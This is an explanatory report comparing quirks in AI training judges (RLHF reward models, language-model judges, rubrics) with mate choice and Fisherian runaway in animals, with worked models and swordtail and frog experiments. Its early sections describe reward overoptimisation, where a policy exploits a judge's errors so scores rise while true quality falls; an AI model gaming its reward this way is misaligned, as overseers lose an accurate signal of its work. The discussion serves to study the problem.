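# Evaluator quirks as selective pressure on trained AI systems: what mate choice in animals can and cannot explain

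## How judges shape AI systems, and how choosers shape animals

Starting in late 2025, OpenAI's chatbots mentioned goblins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the habit to a training signal that happened to favour creature metaphors. A peacock's train takes energy to grow and makes the bird less agile, and the usual explanation for it is that peahens prefer males who have one. Both traits may have arisen because a chooser with a preference repeatedly picked among candidates, and later candidates came to fit that preference.

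Biologists have argued for a century and a half about how mate choice shapes animals such as the peacock, but AI developers encountered a similar problem only recently. In this report, a *judge* is whatever scores an AI system's outputs during training, whether a person, a language model or a smaller model built for the purpose. The *policy* is the AI system in training, treated as a rule for producing an output from a prompt.

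### Training on preferences

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard form comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

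The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which gave them a starting policy. Next they sampled four to nine answers to the same prompt from a model, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking yields a lot of data for the effort, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairwise comparisons. It also doesn't require the contractor to say what makes an answer good.

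People cannot read and rank every answer that a training run produces, so the team used the rankings to fit a *reward model*, a language model altered to take a prompt and an answer and return a single score. Fitting adjusts the model until the difference between two answers' scores matches the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first. A difference of zero means an even chance, and a difference of one point means the contractor would pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

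Next, during reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. This loop repeats over many thousands of prompts. The algorithm uses only the score, not the reason for it. If answers with lists score half a point higher than answers without them, lists become more common, whether or not they help anyone.

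The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximize the reward model's score may exploit that model's errors. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The penalty is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. For each token, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model, times a weight that the developers set. If the starting model opened one answer in five with a compliment and the policy now always does, the penalty for that choice is log 5, or about 1.6, times the weight. If the policy instead always used an opening that the starting model used once in ten thousand answers, the penalty would be about 9.2 times the weight. The penalty therefore discourages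 strange new habits much more than it discourages the spread of existing ones.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them. They also checked how far those preferences were peculiar to individuals. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time, so most of what the models had learned was common to the group. But this kind of check cannot detect a weakness that nearly everyone shares. A preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of an online course on RLHF, notes that average users tend to have this preference, and calls length the surface feature that training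 rewards most.

### Language models as judges

People now do a smaller share of the judging. Lambert's *Lecture 7* estimates that one human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. It also says that AI feedback became the default after some early debate over whether it worked. Leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, however, and some research favours sending the hard cases to people and the rest to models.

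Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from those early debates, that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. The point about length suggests that this understates human bias. The distinction still matters, because careless or idiosyncratic rankings largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while a bias that one language model applies to every comparison becomes a steady difference in the policy's reward.

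The earliest large-scale method of this sort was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic, an AI company, published in 2022. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, such as that answers should be truthful. A language model then read a prompt, some of the principles and two candidate answers, and picked the better answer. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF, with the model's choices replacing the contractors'.

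Many developers have since moved to written scoring guides called rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe a rubric as a set of criteria for judging answers to a given prompt. A judge, often a language model, scores the answer on each criterion, and in the simplest version a weighted sum of those scores becomes the reward. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks a museum curator for five obscure artifacts to exhibit. One criterion is that the answer contains exactly five distinct artifacts, and another is that its language is engaging and stimulates curiosity. A judge can check the first by counting, but the second depends on taste, so two judges could score it differently without either making a mistake.

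Some tasks avoid most of this because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. Developers have relied heavily on such rewards for mathematics and coding. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even for these tasks, a developer may want to reward style or length as well as correctness. Rubrics extend the approach to open-ended tasks, but it then depends strongly on the quality of whatever does the checking.

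### Quirks and overoptimisation

The *true reward* is the quality the trainers want, which the judge's score only approximates. A *quirk* is a judge's preference for a feature that does not make an output better at its task. For example, a judge who prefers numbered lists has a quirk when scoring letters of condolence, but not when scoring recipes, because a list makes a recipe easier to follow.

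Training hard against an imperfect judge can lead to *overoptimisation*, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported an early example. Optimising a policy against a reward model improved its summaries at first, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

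Measuring this properly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the smaller models, using the gold model only to measure how the true reward changed. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

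The curve turned out to be regular. One of their two methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. For this method the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Early on the α term dominates and optimisation helps. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has gone entirely. Larger small models did better, as did models with more comparisons to learn from. The KL penalty was less help than one might hope. In these runs it acted much like stopping the training early, with no measurable improvement in the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

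Their analysis also shows why noise alone is unlikely to explain the results. If the judge's score were the true reward plus well-behaved random error, selecting on the score would partly select for luck. The true reward would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. Because they saw it fall, either the errors were less well behaved than that, or the policy had moved into regions where the small model was systematically wrong.

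Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an overoptimised policy really has improved at earning the judge's approval, but the judge approves of the wrong things. Not every quirk leads to overoptimisation, since a policy can pick up a harmless verbal habit from its judge and keep getting better at everything else.

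### Sexual selection and Fisher's runaway

Animals of the same species differ, and offspring inherit many of those differences through their parents' genes. Individuals whose traits help them survive and breed leave more offspring, so those traits become more common. This is natural selection, and ornaments such as the peacock's train are hard to explain this way. *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of one later theory, recounts that Charles Darwin could not see how natural selection would favour traits he called "injurious" to survival. He proposed that a trait can also spread by helping animals defeat rivals or attract mates, even if it makes them less safe, and he called this sexual selection.

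Mate choice is the part of sexual selection that concerns attraction. The *chooser* is the animal that selects a mate, usually the female in the cases discussed here. An *ornament* is a displayed trait that attracts choosers and may lower survival. One of Darwin's examples was the male Argus pheasant, which displays its finest feathers only in courtship, so Darwin thought their only possible function was to charm females. A male that fails to charm females may mate late in the season or not at all, but the failure doesn't kill him. A male whose ornament gets him killed before he can breed also leaves no offspring, which limits how extravagant ornaments can become.

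Why females have such tastes is harder to explain. An ornament may indicate something useful, such as health, in which case the chooser resembles a judge whose score tracks the true reward. Or the preference may have existed before the ornament, as a by-product of how the animal's senses or brain work. Biologists call this a *sensory bias*.

Ronald Fisher, an English statistician and evolutionary biologist, worked out a third possibility in 1915 and 1930. Suppose that some peahens prefer longer trains, for whatever reason, and that both the preference and the train are heritable. A hen with the preference tends to mate with a long-trained male. Their sons grow long trains and their daughters prefer them, but offspring of both sexes tend to carry both sets of genes. Genes for the ornament and genes for preferring it therefore tend to occur in the same individuals, which is known as *trait-preference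 covariance*. When hens choose long-trained males, they also spread the genes for the preference. The next generation contains more hens with the preference, so long-trained males win more matings than before, and the cycle repeats. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace*, the process stops when the ornament's harm to survival balances its advantage in courtship.

The peacock is still a disputed example of this. *A long tail of truth and beauty* argues that the bird fits neither Fisher's account nor its main rival, the handicap principle, which holds that an ornament is a reliable sign of quality because it burdens the animal that carries it. This section uses the peacock only to illustrate the idea, not as evidence for it.

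### A fixed taste and a moving one

In *exploitation*, a trait changes to fit a fixed preference. In *runaway*, the mechanism Fisher described, the trait and the preference for it push each other further, round after round. Much of what goes wrong in AI training does not require the judge's preference to change.

A judge might mark answers on substance and add one point to any answer that contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on these scores would soon put lists in its travel advice and history lessons, where they do little harm. It would still write condolence letters in prose, because a list would lower a letter's substance score by a point and a half and add only one point. This is exploitation, and further training would not change the pattern.

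In a case of runaway, a second judge starts with the same one-point bonus for lists but grows used to them by reading them. After a few thousand, plain paragraphs look unfinished to the judge, and the bonus rises to two points. The AI system then adds bullet points even to letters of condolence. The judge reads those too, and the bonus rises again.

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first from the policy's behaviour alone, because lists become more common in both. To distinguish them, each judge can re-mark a batch of answers from before training began. The first judge gives the same marks as it did originally, while the second favours lists more than it did before. For the second case, the policy's own output must also have caused the change in taste. A judge whose standards drift for unrelated reasons only changes what the policy is trained towards, and a judge who tires of lists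 pushes the policy back towards prose.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the small reward models stayed fixed while the policy trained, so runaway played no part in what they measured. But developers do update their judges. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons on its latest policy and fitting a new reward model to them, though most of their own comparisons came from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Shan and Shao warn that rubrics that change along with the policy risk creating feedback loops. Updating can also work against runaway, if raters who have seen too many lists begin to mark them down and the new reward model learns to do the same.

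A reward model and a policy do not have offspring together, so an AI version of runaway would need something other than shared inheritance, the link in Fisher's account, to connect them. The remaining questions are how a quirk gets from a judge into a policy and when, if ever, the judge's preference and the policy's quirk grow stronger together.

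## Mathematical models of runaway between trait and preference

### Fisher's argument

Fisher gave his fullest account in *Sexual Reproduction and Sexual Selection*, a chapter of his 1930 book *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. He made the argument entirely in words. He began by claiming that tastes evolve as organs do, so a hen's preference needs an evolutionary explanation as much as a cock's feathers do.

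Suppose cocks with slightly longer tails fly better. A hen who picks one will tend to have sons who fly better, so hens who prefer longer tails leave more descendants. Once such hens are common, the feedback between ornament and preference begins, and it can outlast the original advantage. Tails may keep growing past the length that is best for flying, as long as the gain in matings exceeds the loss in survival.

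Fisher concluded that ornament and preference would advance together "with ever-increasing speed". Unchecked, they would grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the growth so far. Growth would eventually stop when the harm to survival balanced the advantage in mating. It could also stop if so many ornamented males died before the breeding season that the survivors all found mates easily, so that being attractive gave little advantage. Either way, he expected the standstill to last much longer than the growth before it, so most living species would be at a standstill and the most extraordinary plumage would have evolved in short bursts.

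Fisher made an exception for displays that intimidate rival males, which he thought could hardly become extravagant. A male who backs down before a bluff loses out, so rivals should evolve to be harder to impress. A hen who is easily impressed by fine feathers, by contrast, benefits by having attractive sons.

Fisher did not work out how strong the link between ornament and preference has to be before growth accelerates. Biologists had no formal answer until the early 1980s.

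### Kirkpatrick's two genes

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model reduces the problem to two genes. As Drossel explains in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, each animal carries one version of a trait gene, which affects only males, and one version of a preference gene, which affects only females. Males with the ornament version grow the ornament and survive less well. Females with the choosy version are several times more likely to mate with a given ornamented male than with a given plain one, and other females mate at random.

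A round of mating with invented numbers shows how mate choice creates covariance between the ornament gene and the choosy gene. Half the animals carry each gene, with no association between the two. Leaving survival aside for now, choosy females favour ornamented males by three to one, so 75% of their mates are ornamented, compared with 50% for other females. Even if the genes are on different chromosomes and are inherited independently, 53% of the offspring with the ornament gene also carry the choosy gene, compared with 46% of those without it. This is because many offspring have the ornament gene because a choosy mother picked their father, and each of those had at least an even chance of inheriting her choosy gene.

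When this generation mates, ornamented males again father more offspring, and the choosy gene rises from 50% of the population to about 50.4%. Choosy females gain nothing, since all females have the same number of offspring. The gene spreads only because successful males carry it slightly more often than unsuccessful ones. Biologists call this *indirect selection*, and in this example it is weak.

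The last element of the model is the ornament's effect on survival. If the ornament lowers a male's survival by a fifth and choosy females favour it three to one, it dies out when fewer than 12.5% of animals carry the choosy gene and spreads to every male when more than 30% do. For each frequency of the choosy gene in between, the ornament's extra matings exactly offset its extra deaths at one frequency of the ornament. On a graph of the two frequencies, these balance points form a *line of equilibria*.

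Kirkpatrick found that this line is stable. If chance pushes a population off the line, the population returns, though not necessarily to the same point. Selection doesn't move the population along the line. The introduction to *Revisiting Kirkpatrick 1982* (Sridhar, 2020), an interview with Kirkpatrick, summarises the result: selection neither favours nor opposes a strong preference for a harmful trait, but the preference can keep the trait in the population.

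This explains how a harmful ornament can persist, but not the acceleration that Fisher predicted. Mead and Arnold, in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, argue that models with one gene for each trait cannot produce a runaway. Drossel mentions an exception in which females choose from a small group of males and choosy females take an ornamented one whenever the group includes one. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as a runaway. With a single trait gene, the process ends once every male has the ornament, whereas Fisher had in mind ornaments that keep getting larger.

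### Lande's line of equilibria

Many genes affect the length of a tail, and each usually has a small effect. Lande (1981) therefore modelled how the average ornament and the average preference change in a population where both vary continuously. In each generation,

Δz = ½Gβ

Δy = ½Bβ

where *z* is the average ornament and *y* the average preference. *G* is the heritable variation in the ornament, and *B* is the trait-preference covariance. The force of selection on the ornament, β, combines the effect of female choice with the effect of survival, which favours some intermediate size. The factor of ½ appears because only males display the ornament, so selection on it acts on only one of an animal's two parents.

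Lande assumed that every female mates and that her choice does not affect how many young she has, so selection never acts on preference directly, and preference changes only through *B*.

Dividing the second equation by the first shows that preference changes by *B*/*G* units for each unit of change in the ornament, so the population moves along a straight path with that slope. It stops at points where β is zero. These points form a line, and for any size of ornament, however harmful, some strength of preference exactly balances the harm.

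Suppose preference is slightly stronger than needed to maintain the present ornament. The ornament grows, which further reduces survival and brings the population closer to balance. But the covariance also strengthens the preference, which takes the population further from balance. If *B*/*G* is smaller than the slope of the line, the first effect is stronger and the population settles on the line. If *B*/*G* is larger, the second effect is stronger and the population moves away from the line, faster the further it gets.

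The threshold depends on what sort of preference females have. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, distinguish several, including *absolute* and *relative* preferences. A hen with an absolute preference might like 20-centimetre tails best, whatever the other males look like, while one with a relative preference might like tails two centimetres longer than average. If ν measures how far a male can fall from a hen's ideal before she loses interest, and ω measures how far he can depart from the best size for survival before his survival suffers, then a runaway needs *B*/*G* to exceed ν²/ω² with relative preferences and 1 + ν²/ω² with absolute ones. The extra 1 arises because growth in the ornament brings males closer to a fixed ideal, which weakens the pressure for further growth, whereas a relative ideal moves ahead as the males change.

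The condition for absolute preferences is hard to meet. The heritable variation in preference and ornament limits the covariance between them, so *B*/*G* cannot exceed the square root of the ratio of heritable variation in preference to that in the ornament. Preferences would therefore need more heritable variation than ornaments have. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* simulated populations and checked them against Lande's condition in each generation from the 100th to the 10,000th. No run with absolute preferences met it. Mead and Arnold likewise suspect that stable outcomes are the most common in nature, because they require less extreme values.

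Ornaments and preferences can still change rapidly when the line is stable, because chance alters the average traits of any finite population and no selection opposes changes along the line. In *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues simulated pairs of populations that began at the same point on a stable line, with 10,000 pairs for each of 324 combinations of settings. Within about a thousand generations, ornaments and preferences could diverge enough that the two populations largely stopped interbreeding, even with an effective population size of 1,000 or more. Two related species with very different ornaments could therefore have diverged without a runaway.

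Lande and Arnold also considered whether females could act as a brake. Hens carry many of the same plumage genes as cocks, so selection for long tails in males tends to lengthen tails in females, who get no benefit from them. When all the covariance with preference comes from mate choice, this effect slows a runaway but does not change the condition for one.

### A worked example

The following recursion is a simplified illustration made for this reference, not a published model. It treats preference as relative and absorbs Lande's factor of ½ into the other numbers. The trait *z* is the ornament's departure from the best size for survival, and *p* is the preference. Each round they change by

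Δz = G(ap − cz)

Δp = B(ap − cz) − κp

where *a* is the force of choice and *c* the survival cost. The last term, κ, represents the correction that occurs when preferences are costly, and for now it is zero.

The outcome depends on the gap *ap* − *cz*, the amount by which the force of choice exceeds the force of survival. In one round, *ap* changes by *aB* times the gap and *cz* by *cG* times the gap, so the gap changes by a fraction *aB* − *cG*. It grows if *B*/*G* is greater than *c*/*a* and shrinks if *B*/*G* is smaller. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* gives an equivalent condition for the relative-preference version of Lande's model.

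With *G* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4. The gap shrinks by 5% a round when *B* = 0.3 and grows by 10% a round when *B* = 0.6. The table starts with no ornament and a preference of 1, and its last column adds a cost of choosing.

| Round | *B* = 0.3, κ = 0 | *B* = 0.6, κ = 0 | *B* = 0.6, κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | z = 0, p = 1 | z = 0, p = 1 | z = 0, p = 1 |
| 10 | z = 4.0, p = 2.2 | z = 8.0, p = 5.8 | z = 1.7, p = 0.2 |
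| 20 | z = 6.4, p = 2.9 | z = 28.6, p = 18.2 | z = −1.1, p = −0.7 |
| 50 | z = 9.2, p = 3.8 | z = 582, p = 350 | z = −0.3, p = −0.3 |

In the first case, the population approaches an ornament of 10 and a preference of 4, where 0.5 × 4 equals 0.2 × 10. If the initial preference had been 2, the population would have approached an ornament of 20 and a preference of 8 instead. Both points are on the line of equilibria, and which one the population approaches depends on where it began.

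Preference quadruples even in this stable case, so a rise in both preference and trait is not enough to show a runaway. The two cases also look alike early on, with the ornament at 2.3 in one and 3.1 in the other after five rounds. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see whether the increases were getting larger or smaller, which is much harder to measure than whether there had been an increase.

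The recursion can also produce runaway in the opposite direction. If the population starts with *B* = 0.6, an ornament of 1 and no preference, the gap is negative. The ornament then shrinks below its best size for survival, hens come to prefer smaller and smaller ornaments, and this process accelerates too.

### Costs of choosing

A hen who inspects many males spends time and energy, and may expose herself to predators. Lande's model assumes that this affects neither her survival nor the number of her young. Critics attacked that assumption early, and Mead and Arnold report that enthusiasm for the models faded when theorists worked out what could happen if inspecting males reduced either one.

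When having a preference lowers fitness, selection acts against the preference directly, whatever is happening to the ornament. On the line of equilibria the gap is zero, so nothing in the worked example offsets the correction κ*p*. A population on the line therefore moves towards weaker preferences, and the only equilibrium left is the point where both the preference and the ornament are zero. In other models natural selection favours some degree of preference, for instance because it helps females find males of their own species. The equilibrium can then include an ornament, but it is still a single point rather than a line.

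The last column of the table shows how the ornament and preference approach that point when *B* = 0.6 and κ = 0.2. The ornament grows for seven rounds, to about 2.1, while the preference peaks after about three rounds and then declines. By round 12 hens prefer smaller-than-average ornaments, and by round 16 the ornament is below its best size for survival. The two values spiral inwards, and each turn takes about 31 rounds and is less than two-fifths the size of the one before.

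With these numbers, the spiral closes in only if κ is above 0.125. At κ = 0.05, the weaker correction turns runaway in one direction into oscillations that grow by about 3% a round.

A real ornament's size cannot swing ever more widely, because at some size the ornament kills the animal. Yoh Iwasa and Andrew Pomiankowski built such a limit into a 1995 model by making the survival penalty rise with the fourth power of the ornament's departure from its best size, so that small departures barely reduce survival but large ones reduce it greatly. They also assumed that being choosy slightly reduces fitness.

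Drossel describes the resulting cycle. Near the ornament size that is best for survival, small changes in size barely affect survival, so a runaway starts easily. Ornament and preference grow quickly until further growth reduces survival enough to stop them. Being choosy slightly reduces fitness, so the preference then gradually weakens and the ornament shrinks with it. Eventually the ornament is back near the best size for survival, and another runaway starts. Mutations that tend to reduce the ornament can stop the cycle if they are common enough, and the population then settles at a stable equilibrium.

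This is close to the short bursts and long pauses that Fisher predicted, except that the pauses are periods of slow decline. Other theorists have since found cycles under several assumptions, including ordinary survival penalties. Mead and Arnold suggest that cycles could help explain the variety of ornaments in newts, jumping spiders and some birds. The best test would be to follow a population for long enough to see its ornaments grow and shrink, because a population with an extravagant ornament at a single moment could still be in a runaway, have settled on a line of equilibria or be partway through a decline.

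Runaway also stops if the population runs out of heritable variation for further exaggeration, according to the University of British Columbia's course notes in *Sexual Selection*. New mutations may replenish that variation, but not necessarily as fast as strong selection uses it up. These equations leave out this possibility because they hold *G* and *B* constant.

### Why ornaments are usually large

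Lande's equations are as likely to produce tiny ornaments as huge ones, but in nature huge ones are more common. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) reviewed 148 articles on mate preference, covering 97 species. Many of the traits could only be exaggerated. A courtship dance, for example, presumably has no use apart from courtship, so natural selection would favour not dancing at all, and a male cannot dance less than that. But fins, wings and tails can be larger or smaller than is best for survival. Of 40 species in which females judged males by their body structures, 34 clearly favoured exaggeration.

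The other six were doubtful cases. In one bird, the golden-headed cisticola, females seemed to prefer shorter tails, but they may have been choosing males for their agility in flight. Small ornaments are also easy to overlook, though Tazzyman and colleagues doubt that biologists have missed enough of them to make the numbers equal.

They then altered a runaway model to see which differences between large and small ornaments could account for the pattern. First they gave females a larger fitness penalty for preferring small ornaments than for preferring large ones. A runaway towards small ornaments could still happen, but the preference faded sooner afterwards.

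In the next version of the model, small ornaments harm survival more than large ones. This could block runaway toward small ornaments while allowing it toward large ones, but only if the threshold of harm above which runaway stops lies between the two levels. If both levels are below the threshold, runaway could go either way, and if both are above it, runaway cannot happen. There is no obvious reason why so many species would have a threshold between the two levels. It would also be odd if smaller ornaments were generally more harmful than larger ones.

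The third change was to *signalling efficacy*, the effect of a unit of ornament on a male's attractiveness. Large ornaments are easier to see from a distance and to pick out against a busy background, and females may find them easier to compare. Tazzyman and colleagues made efficacy increase with size. In the worked example, this means that *a* rises with ornament size, so growth lowers the threshold *c*/*a* and makes further growth easier, while shrinking raises the threshold. In their model, runaway towards larger ornaments was always possible from some starting points, and runaway towards smaller ones was impossible.

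A stronger force of choice also tends to raise *B*, because choosing creates the covariance. The worked example doesn't show this because it fixes *B* in advance. In the version with constant efficacy, Tazzyman and colleagues found that a runaway requires ¼*a*²*H* to exceed the survival cost, where *H* is the heritable variation in preference. Doubling the force of choice quadruples ¼*a*²*H*.

Their explanation seems the most plausible of the three, although they did not measure efficacy in any animal. They assumed for convenience that efficacy rises exponentially with size, which cannot continue indefinitely. A version in which efficacy rose linearly gave similar results.

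### Runaway without covariance

Runaway in these models depends on the genetic covariance *B*, but biologists have often found little or no such covariance in animals. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) proposed another link between trait and preference, which is that many females adjust their preferences to the males they have met. Some female field crickets, for example, become choosier after hearing more attractive songs.

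Bailey and Moore represent this effect with a coefficient, Ψ. If Ψ is 0.5, a female who meets males whose ornaments are one unit larger comes to prefer ornaments half a unit larger. If Ψ is zero, exposure has no effect, and if it is negative, exposure makes females less choosy, as might happen if they give up choosing when males compete too fiercely.

The average preference now changes in two ways. Selection on the ornament still alters it through the covariance. But when ornaments grow, females also meet larger ornaments, and this changes their preferences directly. The second change equals Ψ times the change in the ornament, so in the worked example *B* becomes *B* + Ψ*G*, and the condition for a runaway becomes

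B/G + Ψ > c/a

With no covariance and Ψ = 0.6, the gap grows by 10% a round, as it did with *B* = 0.6 and no effect of exposure. A covariance of 0.3 and a Ψ of 0.2 are each below the threshold of 0.4, but together they make the gap grow by 5% a round. A Ψ of −0.3 would cancel half of a covariance of 0.6 and make a runaway case stable.

A runaway requires a change in the trait to produce a large enough change in preference. The process linking them need not be genetic, which matters for AI judges and policies. The trait must still vary and pass from one round to the next. If *G* is zero, the ornament stays the same, and so does what females are exposed to.

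Exposure may also help a runaway to start. At first there is no covariance between trait and preference, because females have not yet been choosing. If the trait slightly improves survival, natural selection makes it more common. When Ψ is positive, females who grow up among these males come to prefer the trait, and their choices then create covariance. Fisher's account required females with the preference to leave more descendants before the preference could spread, but here it can appear as soon as the males change.

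Bailey and Moore found that exposure did not move the line of equilibria, because the balance between choice and survival doesn't depend on how preferences arise. Exposure changed only whether a population moved towards the line or away from it. When they added a fitness penalty for choosing, the model still produced cycles, and a positive Ψ made the swings larger.

Their argument depends on Ψ being large and positive in species with extravagant ornaments. They could cite only three attempts to estimate it for mating behaviour. In one of these, Ψ ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4 among populations of a single cricket species. The model also treats Ψ as constant. If females responded less and less as ornaments grew, a runaway could start and then stall once Ψ had fallen far enough.

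Rivalry between males may also cause runaway, without any mate choice. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* describes a model in which a male's aggression depends on how his signal compares with his opponent's. Like Lande's model, it has a line of equilibria, which may be stable or unstable. This conflicts with Fisher's view that threat displays could scarcely become extravagant. But Fisher argued that rivals would learn to see through a bluff, which is a reason to expect the link between signal and aggression to weaken.

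### Preferences learned from others

Females can also learn preferences from one another. In *mate copying*, a female comes to favour the kind of male she has seen another female choose, so a preference can spread without any change in genes.

Copying mate preferences does not necessarily escalate them. *Early in life effects and heredity* describes a model based on mate copying in fruit flies, whose females strongly tend to follow the majority. The model predicts long-lasting local traditions, in which a population keeps preferring one type of male. A female who only adopts the common preference helps maintain it at its current strength.

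Females that copy each other's mate choices can also make mistakes. In the model behind *Inferred Attractiveness*, a young female sees an older one mate and guesses which of the male's features attracted her. She may settle on a feature that didn't matter to the older female (Mendelson, Patricelli and Hebets, 2023, *Could sexual selection be driven by the mistaken inferences of young females?*). For example, an older hen might choose a male for his song, and a young hen watching her might come to prefer males with his unusual crest. Such mistakes keep introducing new preferences, and the model maintains variety in both traits and preferences. Preferences in the model change continually, but not always in the same direction.

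Copying leads to escalation only if learners go further than the people they copy. In *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, Nakahashi (2017) analysed a population in which people learn both how to present themselves and what to look for in a partner. In each round, some people attract a mate and others do not, and the next generation forms an ideal by weighing the average trait of the first group against that of the second.

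Suppose the trait is hat height, and popular people's hats average 12 centimetres while unpopular people's average 8. Learners who only copy the popular group aim for 12. Learners who also want to distance themselves from the unpopular group might aim for 14, above either group's average. If people choose partners in the same way, those with even taller hats become popular in the next round.

Nakahashi found that runaway exaggeration cannot start as long as everyone's ideal value of a trait lies between the population's average and the average of its popular members. Imitating successful people is therefore not enough to produce exaggeration, which requires a strong aversion to those who failed or, less intuitively, an unusually high tolerance of them. Exaggeration is also more likely when people can easily alter the trait and when choosers discriminate sharply.

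When Nakahashi made both the trait and the preference genetic, ideals always stayed within the safe range, and only covariance could cause a runaway. A shortage of choosers made runaway more likely in this version, whereas a surplus generally did in the cultural version.

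## Experiments and field studies of animal choosers

Models of runaway selection start with a preference already in the population and predict what follows. Biologists studying real animals have learned more about where preferences come from than about what happens to them afterwards. One reason is that an experimenter can test a female's taste for a new ornament in an afternoon, but feedback between ornament and preference takes generations.

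### Where a preference could come from

A female may choose an ornamented male for what he provides, such as food, a safe territory or help with the young. In *Endless forms of sexual selection*, Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019) call these direct benefits and suggest that they matter most when animals must choose quickly, as migrating songbirds do. If this explanation is right, females who get the males they prefer should raise more young than females who don't.

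According to the *good genes* explanation, the ornament is also informative, but about what the offspring will inherit, such as resistance to disease. The ornament has to burden a weak male more than a strong one, or weak males would grow it too. If this explanation is right, ornamented males' offspring should survive better, even in species whose males contribute nothing but sperm.

The good-genes explanation of mate choice has a problem called the lek paradox, after the display grounds where males of some species gather. If every female picks the male with the best genes, those genes should soon spread to all males, leaving no genetic differences to choose between. Theorists have proposed two solutions. A male's ornament may depend on his overall condition, and so many genes affect condition that new mutations keep replenishing the variation. Or parasites may keep evolving, so that the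 best genes in one generation are not the best in the next.

The evidence for good genes is mixed. According to *Darwin Versus Wallace*, peacocks with more eyespots on their trains have fathered larger offspring that survived better, but eyespot numbers among feral peacocks vary too little to explain which males mate. A meta-analysis across species suggests that choosy females gain attractive sons more than good genes (Prokop, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2012, *Meta-analysis suggests choosy females get sexy sons more than "good genes"*).

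The Fisher process predicts attractive sons and covariance between trait and preference. Neither result is decisive, because female choice for good genes or direct benefits can also produce both. Finding no covariance would therefore be stronger evidence against the Fisher process than a positive covariance would be for it.

A more distinctive prediction of sensory bias is that females should prefer an ornament their own species has never had. The preference should also have an explanation in some other part of the animal's life, such as feeding. Male water mites, for instance, court by vibrating like prey, and females respond by hunting. Males of some Mexican fish have a yellow tail band that resembles the worms females eat.

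### Ornaments that a species lacks

Male green swordtails, small freshwater fish from Mexico and Central America, have a "sword", a long coloured extension on the lower edge of the tail fin. Males of a close relative, the southern platyfish, have no sword. In 1990 Alexandra Basolo reported attaching plastic swords to male platyfish and letting females choose between a male with a coloured sword and one with a transparent sword. The transparent sword controlled for any effect of the attachment on how the male swam. Females spent more time near the males with coloured swords.

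The preference may have evolved before the sword. But platyfish might also descend from ancestors with swords, and the females might have kept the preference after the males lost them. Genetic studies in the 1990s made this second explanation a serious possibility by suggesting that swords had appeared and disappeared more than once. Basolo then tested *Priapella*, a more distant relative that also lacks swords, and found the same preference. This makes the first explanation more likely, since the second would now require swords to have been lost much further back.

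These experiments don't show what the females liked about the sword. In 1998 Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed female green swordtails videos of courting males. The females preferred a male with a sword to the same male without one, but not to a swordless male enlarged to the same total length. The females may therefore have an underlying preference for big males, and growing a sword may be a way to look big that takes fewer resources than growing a larger body.

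Túngara frogs are the other classic case. A male's call begins with a whine, to which he may add short notes called chucks. The chucks attract both females and frog-eating bats. Michael Ryan and Stanley Rand played calls from two loudspeakers and recorded which one each female approached. Females of a related species whose males never produce chucks favoured calls with chucks added.

Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, list the frogs as a notable example of sensory bias, but warn that some such studies ignored how closely the tested species were related. Two sister species that share a preference may have inherited it from one recent ancestor, so their shared preference is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

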